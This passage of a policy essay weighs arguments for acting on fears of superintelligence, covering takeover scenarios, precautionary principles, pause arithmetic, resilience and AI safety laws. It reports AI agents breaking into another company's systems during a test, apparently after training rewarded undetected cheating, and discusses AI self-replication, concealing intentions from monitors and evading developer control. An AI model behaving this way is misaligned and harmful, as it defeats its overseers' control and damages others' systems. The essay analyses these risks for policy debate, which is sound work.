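Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who are sceptical of most predictions of AI doom, asked why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. They also thought extinction was the wrong standard, since the nuclear war that RAND set aside would kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. Both criticisms seem right. A believer in the chess argument would add that RAND examined only methods people already know about, and that a superintelligence might find another.

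Dubber and Lazar offer a scenario of their own that doesn't require superintelligence. They expect governments to build AI agents that carry out cyberattacks without human direction, because such weapons are cheap, easy to deny and able to retaliate after a country's leaders are dead. Military rivalry would push governments to use these agents before testing them properly. An agent that got out of control could copy itself onto computers around the world and attack supplies of power, water and fuel. Defenders might never be sure they had removed every copy.

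They support this with evidence about each stage of a cyberattack. AI tools can already do most of the stages separately, and agents are weakest at deciding for themselves what to do inside a target's network. They answer critics who say such agents would be too fragile by citing WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple pieces of malware that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without being able to adapt at all. They concede that running a large model across scattered computers would be slow and difficult, but consider it an engineering problem.

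Dubber and Lazar's paper seems to have had much less public attention than "AI 2027", but a year later the Hugging Face attack made part of it more believable. But the agents in the attack weren't military weapons, and they didn't establish a permanent presence across the internet. Breakthrough Journal attributes their behaviour to impossible tasks, disabled safeguards and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. The paper's scenario is compatible with that explanation, since it doesn't depend on an AI having desires of its own.

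Being specific changed both what Dubber and Lazar were warning about and the remedy they proposed. Their definition of a catastrophe starts at around the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. They doubt that governments could enforce a ban on these weapons, and they recommend dividing up networks, keeping manual controls and storing important records on paper. A water company could start on these measures now, and they would be worth taking even if the only attackers were human, but they would do little against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

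### Why a detailed story is less probable

Each detail in a story is another thing that has to be true. Suppose a scenario has five steps. An AI escapes its developer's control, gets money, persuades people to work for it, has them make a germ, and then kills everyone who survives the first outbreak. If each step has a 40 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

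0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. If the writer adds that the AI gets its money by fraud, and fraud accounts for half of the ways it could get money, the chance falls to about half a percent.

The longer story may still be more convincing. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second, in which the invasion provided a reason for the break.

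Refuting a single scenario also does little to reduce the total risk. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance, so the total risk is 10 percent. If a biologist proves that one route is impossible, the total falls only to about 9 percent.

The calculation changes if the routes share a step. Suppose all ten require the AI to hide its intentions, and better monitoring cuts the chance of that step from 40 percent to 10. The total risk falls by three-quarters, to about 2.5 percent. Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in any of their scenarios: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help while concealing its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. Soares would reject the first, since he expects us to die as a side effect. The other three are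 close to what any takeover would require, and people can look for them without knowing which route an AI would take. A sceptic might learn more by asking for a list of such requirements than by asking for a specific scenario.

The arithmetic can mislead in both directions. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of doubtful steps can make almost anything look impossible, especially if the calculation ignores that an AI which failed at one step could try another way. Nobody can count the unknown routes, so someone who relies on them can make the total as large as he likes. But the known routes are some guide to the unknown ones. If every route that anyone described had failed on inspection, we should be less worried about the rest. The RAND study is mildly worrying in this respect, since only one of its three routes clearly failed.

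### Jonas and Dupuy on imagining disaster

Both sides so far have treated a scenario as evidence about what will happen. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas instead wanted people to imagine disasters so that they would recognise what they value and fear for it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology can do harm that nobody has experienced, so we can't rely on memory for a warning. He also thought that people recognise what they value mainly when they see it threatened. We would hardly think of life as sacred, for instance, if nobody ever killed. He therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people have a duty to imagine the distant harm their technology might do and a second duty to let the idea frighten them, since fear for strangers not yet born doesn't come by itself.

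Jonas would probably have disagreed with people who refuse to describe how an AI catastrophe might happen. But he thought that imagining a disaster could help us find out what we care about even if the disaster was merely possible. This partly answers the problem of improbable details, because a story that is almost certainly false can still be useful. For example, many readers of the "AI 2027" ending in which humans keep control may discover that they don't want a small committee to rule the world either. However, a reader who has made himself afraid of a story may also come to think it probable, and Jonas's method does little to prevent this.

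The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who was influenced by Jonas, argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "For an Enlightened Doomsaying") that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it. He therefore doubts that the problem is a lack of imagination or information. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible before 1914, and perfectly natural once it had begun.

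Dupuy's remedy is to think of the catastrophe as if it were already fixed, so that it feels real to people in time for them to prevent it. He illustrates this with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning. When his neighbours ask who has died, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that what Noah said won't be true. Dupuy knows that the remedy is paradoxical, because a future that people can prevent isn't fixed.

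Some reactions to AI fit his diagnosis. Some voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct but didn't rank the issue as important, and the heads of leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, instead explains the companies' behavior by saying that each feels locked in a race with the others. People in that position may fully believe in the danger but see no way to stop on their own.

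A larger difficulty in applying Dupuy to superintelligence is that he assumes people have the knowledge and lack only the belief. Noah's neighbours knew what a flood was, and Bergson knew what a war was, but experts disagree about whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic at all. Someone who hears the warning and does nothing may be failing to believe what he knows, or he may have considered the arguments and found them weak. His behaviour would look the same either way, but mourning in advance is a reasonable way to persuade him only if he already has the knowledge.

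## The case for acting under deep uncertainty, and the case against

A legislator may find the warnings about superintelligence neither convincing nor absurd and still have to vote on whether to act on them. More research might eventually settle the question, but waiting for it could be a mistake. Philosophers and lawyers have debated for decades how to make such decisions, mostly about pollution and climate change, and several of their rules can be applied to AI fairly easily.

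### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under the text, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. A government can still decide that a measure costs too much.

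In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and they wanted the activity's proponents to bear the burden of proof.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weakest versions of the precautionary principle sensible. He objects to stronger ones because precautions also create dangers, so a rule against everything that might do harm would forbid the precautions too. A drug regulator who followed such a rule could neither approve a new heart medicine, because it might have unknown side effects, nor reject it, because patients might die without it.

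For superintelligence, the weak form of the precautionary principle answers only the objection that nobody has proved the danger. That is probably enough to justify measures that impose little burden, such as making companies report incidents. A ban would impose a far larger burden, so its supporters need a rule for when legislators should accept one that large.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

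The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in 2006, starting from maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, retells Gardiner's example. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea how likely each outcome is would be wise to follow maximin and choose B.

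Maximin often gives bad advice, however. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid dropping from 6 to 5. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
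3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Superintelligence seems to meet the condition about likelihoods, since even the experts who offer figures describe them as guesses. But Sunstein distinguishes such uncertainty from ignorance, in which people can't say what the bad outcomes are. Maximin compares worst outcomes, so it can't be applied under ignorance. The rule can therefore be used for a named outcome, such as loss of human control, but not for an unspecified danger.

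It is much less clear that people care little about the gains. Anyone with a disease that a superintelligence might cure would care a great deal, and Bostrom thinks every really great future depends on building one. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Extinction is a natural candidate. But most people accept a tiny risk of death to have dinner across town, and it isn't obvious that they would refuse every such trade on behalf of humanity. A temporary pause meets the condition more easily than a permanent ban because it only delays the gains.

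Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but the cautious option also has to avoid unacceptable outcomes. A ban might fail because a government built the system in secret, perhaps with less care than the companies would have taken. If extinction is possible under a ban too, both options have the same worst case and maximin doesn't favor either. A supporter of the ban would then have to argue that it makes extinction less likely, which requires some view about probabilities.

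### Whether the threat is realistic

Maximin would require governments to guard against any imagined catastrophe that was bad enough, unless the threat also had to be realistic. But "realistic" can't just mean "probable enough", because Gardiner's rule is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities.

David Resnik, another philosopher, has suggested asking whether there are scientific arguments for a threat. He would consider whether the hypothesis is coherent, explains things, resembles known cases, and is simple and precise. By these standards, the fear of superintelligence has some support. No known law makes human intelligence the highest possible, people have come to dominate less intelligent animals, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems without permission. But the fear does badly on precision, as those who make the argument from chess concede.

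Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's intentions on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations then ruled the collision out.

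The example partly supports their opponents, because astronomers were right to take the asteroid seriously and keep watching it even though it was speculative in this sense. But they based their 2 percent on a well-tested theory of orbits and knew which observations would settle the matter, and nobody has either for superintelligence.

The fear that a particle collider would make a black hole isn't realistic enough to justify precaution, because physicists refuted it. Nobody has refuted the fear of superintelligence as convincingly, but that alone doesn't make it realistic, since nobody can refute Andrew Ng's example of hostile aliens either. There is more reason to fear superintelligence than the aliens, because companies are trying to build it and existing AI systems sometimes do what their makers tried to prevent. Loss of control therefore seems realistic enough to justify some precaution.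 The general claim that something much cleverer than us may be dangerous doesn't justify precaution unless somebody specifies an outcome and gives a reason to expect it.

Some philosophers doubt that a single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that several different practices from navigation match our intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

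### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* rejects the precautionary principle in general but keeps a narrow version, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for the most serious risks. When a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks regulators may do best to identify the worst cases and guard against them. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports extra caution on the grounds that politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

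That reason was developed for problems such as climate change, and it applies less well to AI if superintelligence is a few years away. A senator might then live to see the benefit, but still couldn't prove to voters that it existed.

In the 2024 essay, Sunstein names AI as a possible case for maximin, then lists possible reasons not to use it. Removing the worst case might impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or even "miracles", or create new risks that are just as uncertain. A permanent ban on superintelligence could do all three. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and calls his conclusion a "mildly desperate" request for help.

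### What a pause could reveal

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a government can let a company build a powerful system now or make it wait a few years. The system brings a benefit B. With probability p it is dangerous and also causes a loss L, for a net result of B − L. Waiting causes a loss d. If the system is dangerous, there is a chance q that people discover this during the wait and never build it. If nobody discovers a danger, the company builds the system after the wait.

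The expected value of building now is

B − pL,

and the expected value of waiting is

B − pL + pq(L − B) − d.

The extra term in the middle is the value of finding out. With probability pq the system is dangerous and people learn this in time, so they avoid the loss but also give up the benefit. Waiting is therefore better when

p·q·(L − B) > d.

If B = 10, L = 110, q = 0.5 and d = 1, in invented units, waiting is the better choice when p × 0.5 × 100 is greater than 1, so p only has to exceed 2 percent. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is well above that threshold, and LeCun's is below it.

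The table gives the result of each choice in each case, with a permanent ban added.

| Choice | Harmless system | Dangerous system, with signs a pause would reveal | Dangerous system, without such signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Wait, and build unless the danger shows | 9 | −1 | −101 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If q is 0, there are never any signs to find, and the middle column no longer applies. Waiting is then worse than building now by exactly 1, whether or not the system is dangerous. A larger L doesn't change this, because people who wait and learn nothing suffer the same loss a little later. A fear too vague for anyone to look for the danger is therefore a poor reason for this kind of pause, even if the fear is correct.

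A danger that a pause would not reveal can still be a reason for a ban, but a ban needs its own argument. Never building is worth 0, so it beats building now when p is greater than B/L, or about 9 percent. If a pause has an even chance of revealing the danger, building now is best when p is below 2 percent, waiting is best between 2 and 15 percent, and never building is best above 15 percent. If the chance of discovery is below about 11 percent, waiting is never the best of the three options, whatever the value of p. People who think a superintelligence would hide its intentions perfectly should therefore argue for a ban rather than a pause.

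People can sometimes have a good chance of detecting a danger without knowing what form it will take. The doctors who quarantined the Apollo crews couldn't describe a lunar microbe, but they could recognize illness in mice exposed to lunar material. AI researchers would need a comparable test, such as one that shows whether a system is concealing its capabilities. The RAND study's list of requirements offers a few things to look for, including an AI's attempts to gain control of physical systems.

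The example leaves out at least two things. First, researchers might use a pause to invent better methods of control, which would reduce the danger without first detecting it. Many supporters want a pause mainly for this reason, and it could justify waiting even if q were 0, although researchers would still need a rough idea of what they were trying to prevent. Second, people may discover a danger while companies continue to build, so a pause meant to detect danger is worthwhile only if people would learn more from it than from monitoring continued development.

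A pause is a precaution that keeps a choice open. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an article by Sunstein, compares such precautions to financial options, where a buyer pays a small sum now to be able to choose later. A pause delays the technology's benefits, and it achieves very little if no new information will arrive before the choice has to be made.

### Who has to prove what

The calculation assumes that people build the system if they find nothing wrong with it. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence would instead keep development illegal until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The pause would therefore continue even if researchers found nothing wrong. If the evidence needed for that consensus never arrived, the pause would have the same effect as a permanent ban and give up the same benefits.

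In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, says that nobody currently knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. Because so much is at stake, he wants those who say there is nothing to worry about to provide very strong evidence. He thinks most of the reassurances he has heard are intuitions rather than arguments.

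There is a practical case for making developers prove that their systems are safe, since they know the most about them, can pay for tests, and stand to profit. But such proof can be impossible to provide. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring particular trials, which can show that a medicine is safe enough for its purpose without proving that it will never hurt anyone. There is no agreed equivalent of these trials for a superintelligence.

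Narayanan and Kapoor object that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this explains much of the opposition to California's earlier AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The point is serious, but it applies to both sides. People who don't want to live with the risk of extinction may also be reasonable, and a company that builds a superintelligence does not ask for their consent.

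The first full International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in January 2025, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave them unprepared or make prevention impossible. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge had in mind technologies that become entrenched over years, while the report describes a risk that the time to act could disappear much faster. It mentions two partial remedies: early warning systems that trigger stricter measures when new evidence appears, and requirements for evidence of safety before a release.

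Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for strong intervention may weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders does the most to stop an epidemic before it has spread, when officials know the least about it. By the time they know more, closing borders may no longer help. The comparison works for harms that spread by themselves, such as software that copies itself. But it supports acting early only if the early measure is the right one, and border closures can be mistakes.

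Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating tends to favour doing nothing. They compare this demand to the calls for more research that tobacco companies made in the 1960s and oil companies made in the 1980s to delay regulation. They also think the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and familiar, easily measured harms are easier to study than new ones. A danger without precedent could therefore be serious and still appear in few studies.

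The tobacco comparison is only partly fair, since scientists in the 1960s had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer and the companies were denying it, while the evidence on superintelligence is thin. But the remedy that Casper and his co-authors propose doesn't depend on the comparison. They want the first AI laws to produce evidence, for example by making developers register their models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders assess risks. In the waiting example, such laws raise q without stopping anybody's work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Casper's group about much else, also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself.

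### People harmed by precaution

A pause or a ban could lead to a very large number of deaths, and the people who die would be hard to identify. A patient who dies in 2040 of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured in 2035 won't appear in news stories about AI policy.

Bengio replies that finding the cure for cancer a bit later is worthwhile if it reduces the risk that everyone dies. Whether he is right depends on how long the delay is and how much it reduces the risk. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a superintelligence could prevent a tenth of these deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075 percent of a world population of about 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points.

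That is a low threshold, so Bengio's reply is strong if a delay lowers the risk. If it doesn't, the patients die without any reduction in risk. The figure also leaves out future generations, who would make the case for delay much stronger, and the possibility that ordinary AI could find many of the same cures. A permanent ban is harder to defend this way, because its harms continue every year while the reduction in risk has a limit.

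### Enormous losses and invented probabilities

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any chance of it seems to justify almost any precaution. In the waiting example, raising L from 110 to 110,000 lowers the threshold for p from 2 percent to about 0.002 percent. If L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies the precaution. Someone who accepted this reasoning would also have to take seriously the claim that banning superintelligence will lead to extinction, perhaps because only a superintelligence could stop some future plague. They would then face a possible infinite loss with or without a ban, and would have no way to choose between them.

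In decision theory, the philosopher Martin Peterson showed that rules giving priority to avoiding fatal outcomes conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. Defenders of the precautionary principle replied that it was meant for deep uncertainty, where his results didn't apply. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* argues that they do apply under deep uncertainty, even if people can't compare the values at stake.

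Supporters of precaution can avoid the worst of this by not treating any loss as infinite. The death of 8 billion people would be an enormous loss but a finite one, and a finite loss stops mattering when its probability is low enough. Gardiner's realism condition also excludes most far-fetched dangers before anyone calculates expected losses. But applying the condition takes judgement, so it won't settle disagreements about which dangers are realistic.

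Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe are meaningless because forecasters have neither past records, as insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players have of the deck. Sunstein quotes a similar point from the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

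One reply is that a legislator who refuses to estimate p still has to act. If waiting is better whenever p exceeds 2 percent, voting to go ahead makes sense only for someone who thinks p is lower than that. He doesn't need an exact figure, only a view about whether p is above or below 2 percent. Regulators do something similar in breakeven analysis. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the low end of that range.

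But breakeven analysis settles a question only if the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the breakeven point, and estimates for superintelligence fall on both sides. The other numbers in the waiting example are just as uncertain as p, particularly q. Some theorists recommend treating all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary. A legislator can't use the calculation to decide how to vote, but he can see from it that he should ask witnesses both how likely the danger is and how a pause would reveal it.

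### Emergency powers

Frightened governments may take powers that do more damage than the thing they fear. Narayanan and Kapoor give American examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to share bomb-making information on the internet. The version that became law was much narrower. In the same period, the federal government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

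Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls on AI to grow in a similar way. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Rivals can match the leading models within months. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading might begin by licensing a few companies and later feel compelled to control openly published models and even research papers. They therefore ask supporters of strong measures to say in advance where they would stop.

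It is fair to ask which powers would be more than enough to prevent the danger, but people with an unspecified fear will find this especially hard to answer because they can't easily judge that without saying what the danger is. New Humanist suggests that legislators should debate such laws in public, limit their scope, allow challenges and make them reversible. It notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless legislators renewed it. A sunset clause would suit a pause well but a ban on superintelligence less well, because a deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse without anyone deciding that the danger had passed.

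A careful law passed in calm times may also prevent a worse one. Governments often take their broadest powers just after a disaster, when few politicians want to argue for restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments that neglect ordinary precautions may be forced to take extraordinary ones later. Anyone who worries about emergency powers therefore has some reason to support modest rules now, though the same worry is a good reason to oppose any rule that gives officials wide discretion.

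### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They compare it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation depends on a few control points, so one leaked model or one cheaper training method can defeat it. Resilience spreads the defences out. For example, a hospital that patches its software and keeps backups has some protection against any attacker, human or AI, regardless of which company's model the attacker used.

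Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs that search for software flaws have been far better than unaided people at parts of the job, and anyone can download them. Attackers use them, but so do defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can fix what they find. During the transition, teenagers brought down major websites and worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but governments got through it without restricting who could own a computer.

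To guard against biological weapons, they want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and officials to track dangerous materials. They also recommend defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They call most of these measures "no regret" policies because they would be useful even if their view of AI proved wrong. They admit that the American government has done little of this so far. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order.

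Resilience has a limit. A society can recover from a cyberattack or a bad epidemic, but not from extinction, and probably not from a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same defences would hinder an AI that had gone wrong, and that organisations test systems in minor roles before trusting them with major ones, so any system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail the early tests.

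The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this answer because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But the attack was limited and people contained it, as a believer in resilience would expect.

The larger disagreement is about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop. It would then become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Hospitals and power companies won't have time to adapt if that is right, but they will if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change takes decades.

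Some resilience measures could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openly released models, partly so that defenders everywhere can use them and no company becomes too powerful. They acknowledge that this could help release an uncontrollable system if they are wrong about superintelligence. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

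### Policies for many futures

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing policies when experts can't agree on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in 2003. Analysts start with a policy, rather than with a forecast as they usually do, and use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the futures where it fails have in common, change the policy to deal with those, and test it again. The goal is a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

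RAND researchers used this method on a water plan in Southern California. They found that the plan would do badly mainly if the climate became drier, imported supplies fell and less rain soaked into the ground. The local agency didn't have to know whether this would happen. It could save water and store more of it underground early on, watch for warning signs, and build more expensive infrastructure only if those signs appeared.

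A similar approach to AI would favour measures that help if the danger is real and do little harm if it is imaginary. Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for power grids all seem to qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor use much the same test, preferring policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Building as fast as possible fails this test, and so does a permanent ban, which would give up great benefits if superintelligence were safe.

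Analysts can only test a policy in futures that somebody has imagined, however, such as one in which a system hides its intentions for two years. They also have to decide what counts as tolerable. In the table above, a permanent ban is the only choice that never ends in disaster, so someone who counts a score of 0 as tolerable will call it the robust option, but someone who regards the loss of 10 as a disaster for the sick and the poor will not. The method makes this disagreement easier to see but can't resolve it.

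### If other countries don't wait

A country that pauses alone still faces the danger if a rival keeps building. It accepts the disadvantages of delay but gets little protection, which is why many critics think no government will agree to stop.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to argue that a pause can be in a country's own interest. It models two states that can each race or pause, and assumes that racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both. Each state compares that risk with the advantage of winning and the disadvantage of losing. If the two are nearly equal in capability and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it more, each prefers that both pause but worries that the other will cheat. If they fear it more still, each will pause whatever the other does. The model also suggests that uncertainty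 about whether anyone can build a superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can count on winning.

So enough fear can lead even a self-interested country to support a treaty. This result depends a good deal on the assumed 15 percent risk. In this model, a president who thinks the risk is close to zero will want to race, and President Trump's speech at the United Nations suggests that he would. Some of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check their reasoning without trusting them.

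Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They accept that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause extinction, but say the risk is generally agreed to be above zero. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and think it covers threats to human existence as well as to the environment. Human rights law also requires states to protect the right to life. From this they conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though no treaty mentions it.

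Both legal steps are open to dispute. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has said that the right to life requires states to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable" threats. A lawyer could argue that loss of control is foreseeable because so many experts have warned of it, or unforeseeable because none of them can say how it would happen. Counting any risk above zero as foreseeable seems too low a standard, since it would oblige states to prepare even for the aliens in Ng's example.

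The obligation would also be hard to enforce against the two countries that matter most. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has ratified it but doesn't let individuals bring complaints to the committee that oversees it. Even a government that accepted the argument could probably choose how to comply, and it might claim to have done enough by requiring companies to report accidents.

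## How a law can define a danger nobody has described

A legislature that acts on the fear of superintelligence has to tell companies what they must do or stop doing, and at what point. Companies, inspectors and judges all have to be able to recognise that point, so anyone drafting the law has to pick a definition even though the term is still disputed. When a member of the House of Lords asked about superintelligence, the British government replied that people were still debating how to define it and whether anyone could build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

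### Why a duty needs a trigger

Some laws work well without saying exactly what is forbidden. A ban on careless driving is vaguer than a speed limit, but courts can apply it because they know how careful drivers behave. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, without listing the ways a worker might get hurt. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. Inspectors and judges can apply this broad duty because they have seen thousands of factories and building sites, but nobody has comparable experience with a superintelligence.

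Courts tolerate less vagueness in criminal laws. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was, and they kept disagreeing. The Court saw no general problem with phrases like "substantial risk" when judges apply them to something a person actually did. Congress could therefore probably punish a company for taking a substantial risk with a real model. A law that required judges to imagine what that model might one day lead to would be harder to defend.

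### Lists of harms in California, New York and Europe

One solution is to list the catastrophes and set a minimum size for them. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" and could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a person did them. A final item covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which could include a catastrophe nobody had thought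 of.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules informed by evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also said that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

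A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to judging models by their size can't fully explain the veto. A more likely explanation is that SB 53 requires much less than the bill he vetoed. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model.

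SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
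- evade the control of its developer or user.

The item about evading control comes close to naming an outcome, since it applies however the model gets away and whatever it does next. The casualty figure gives a court something to measure. But a gradual loss of control, in which no single incident killed 50 people, would fall outside the definition. A company could also argue that a catastrophe was not "foreseeable" if nobody could describe how it would happen.

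The Hugging Face attack shows another way a list can miss something important. Under SB 53 companies must report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but it was a test of hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether that exclusion applies.

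New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in return for amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

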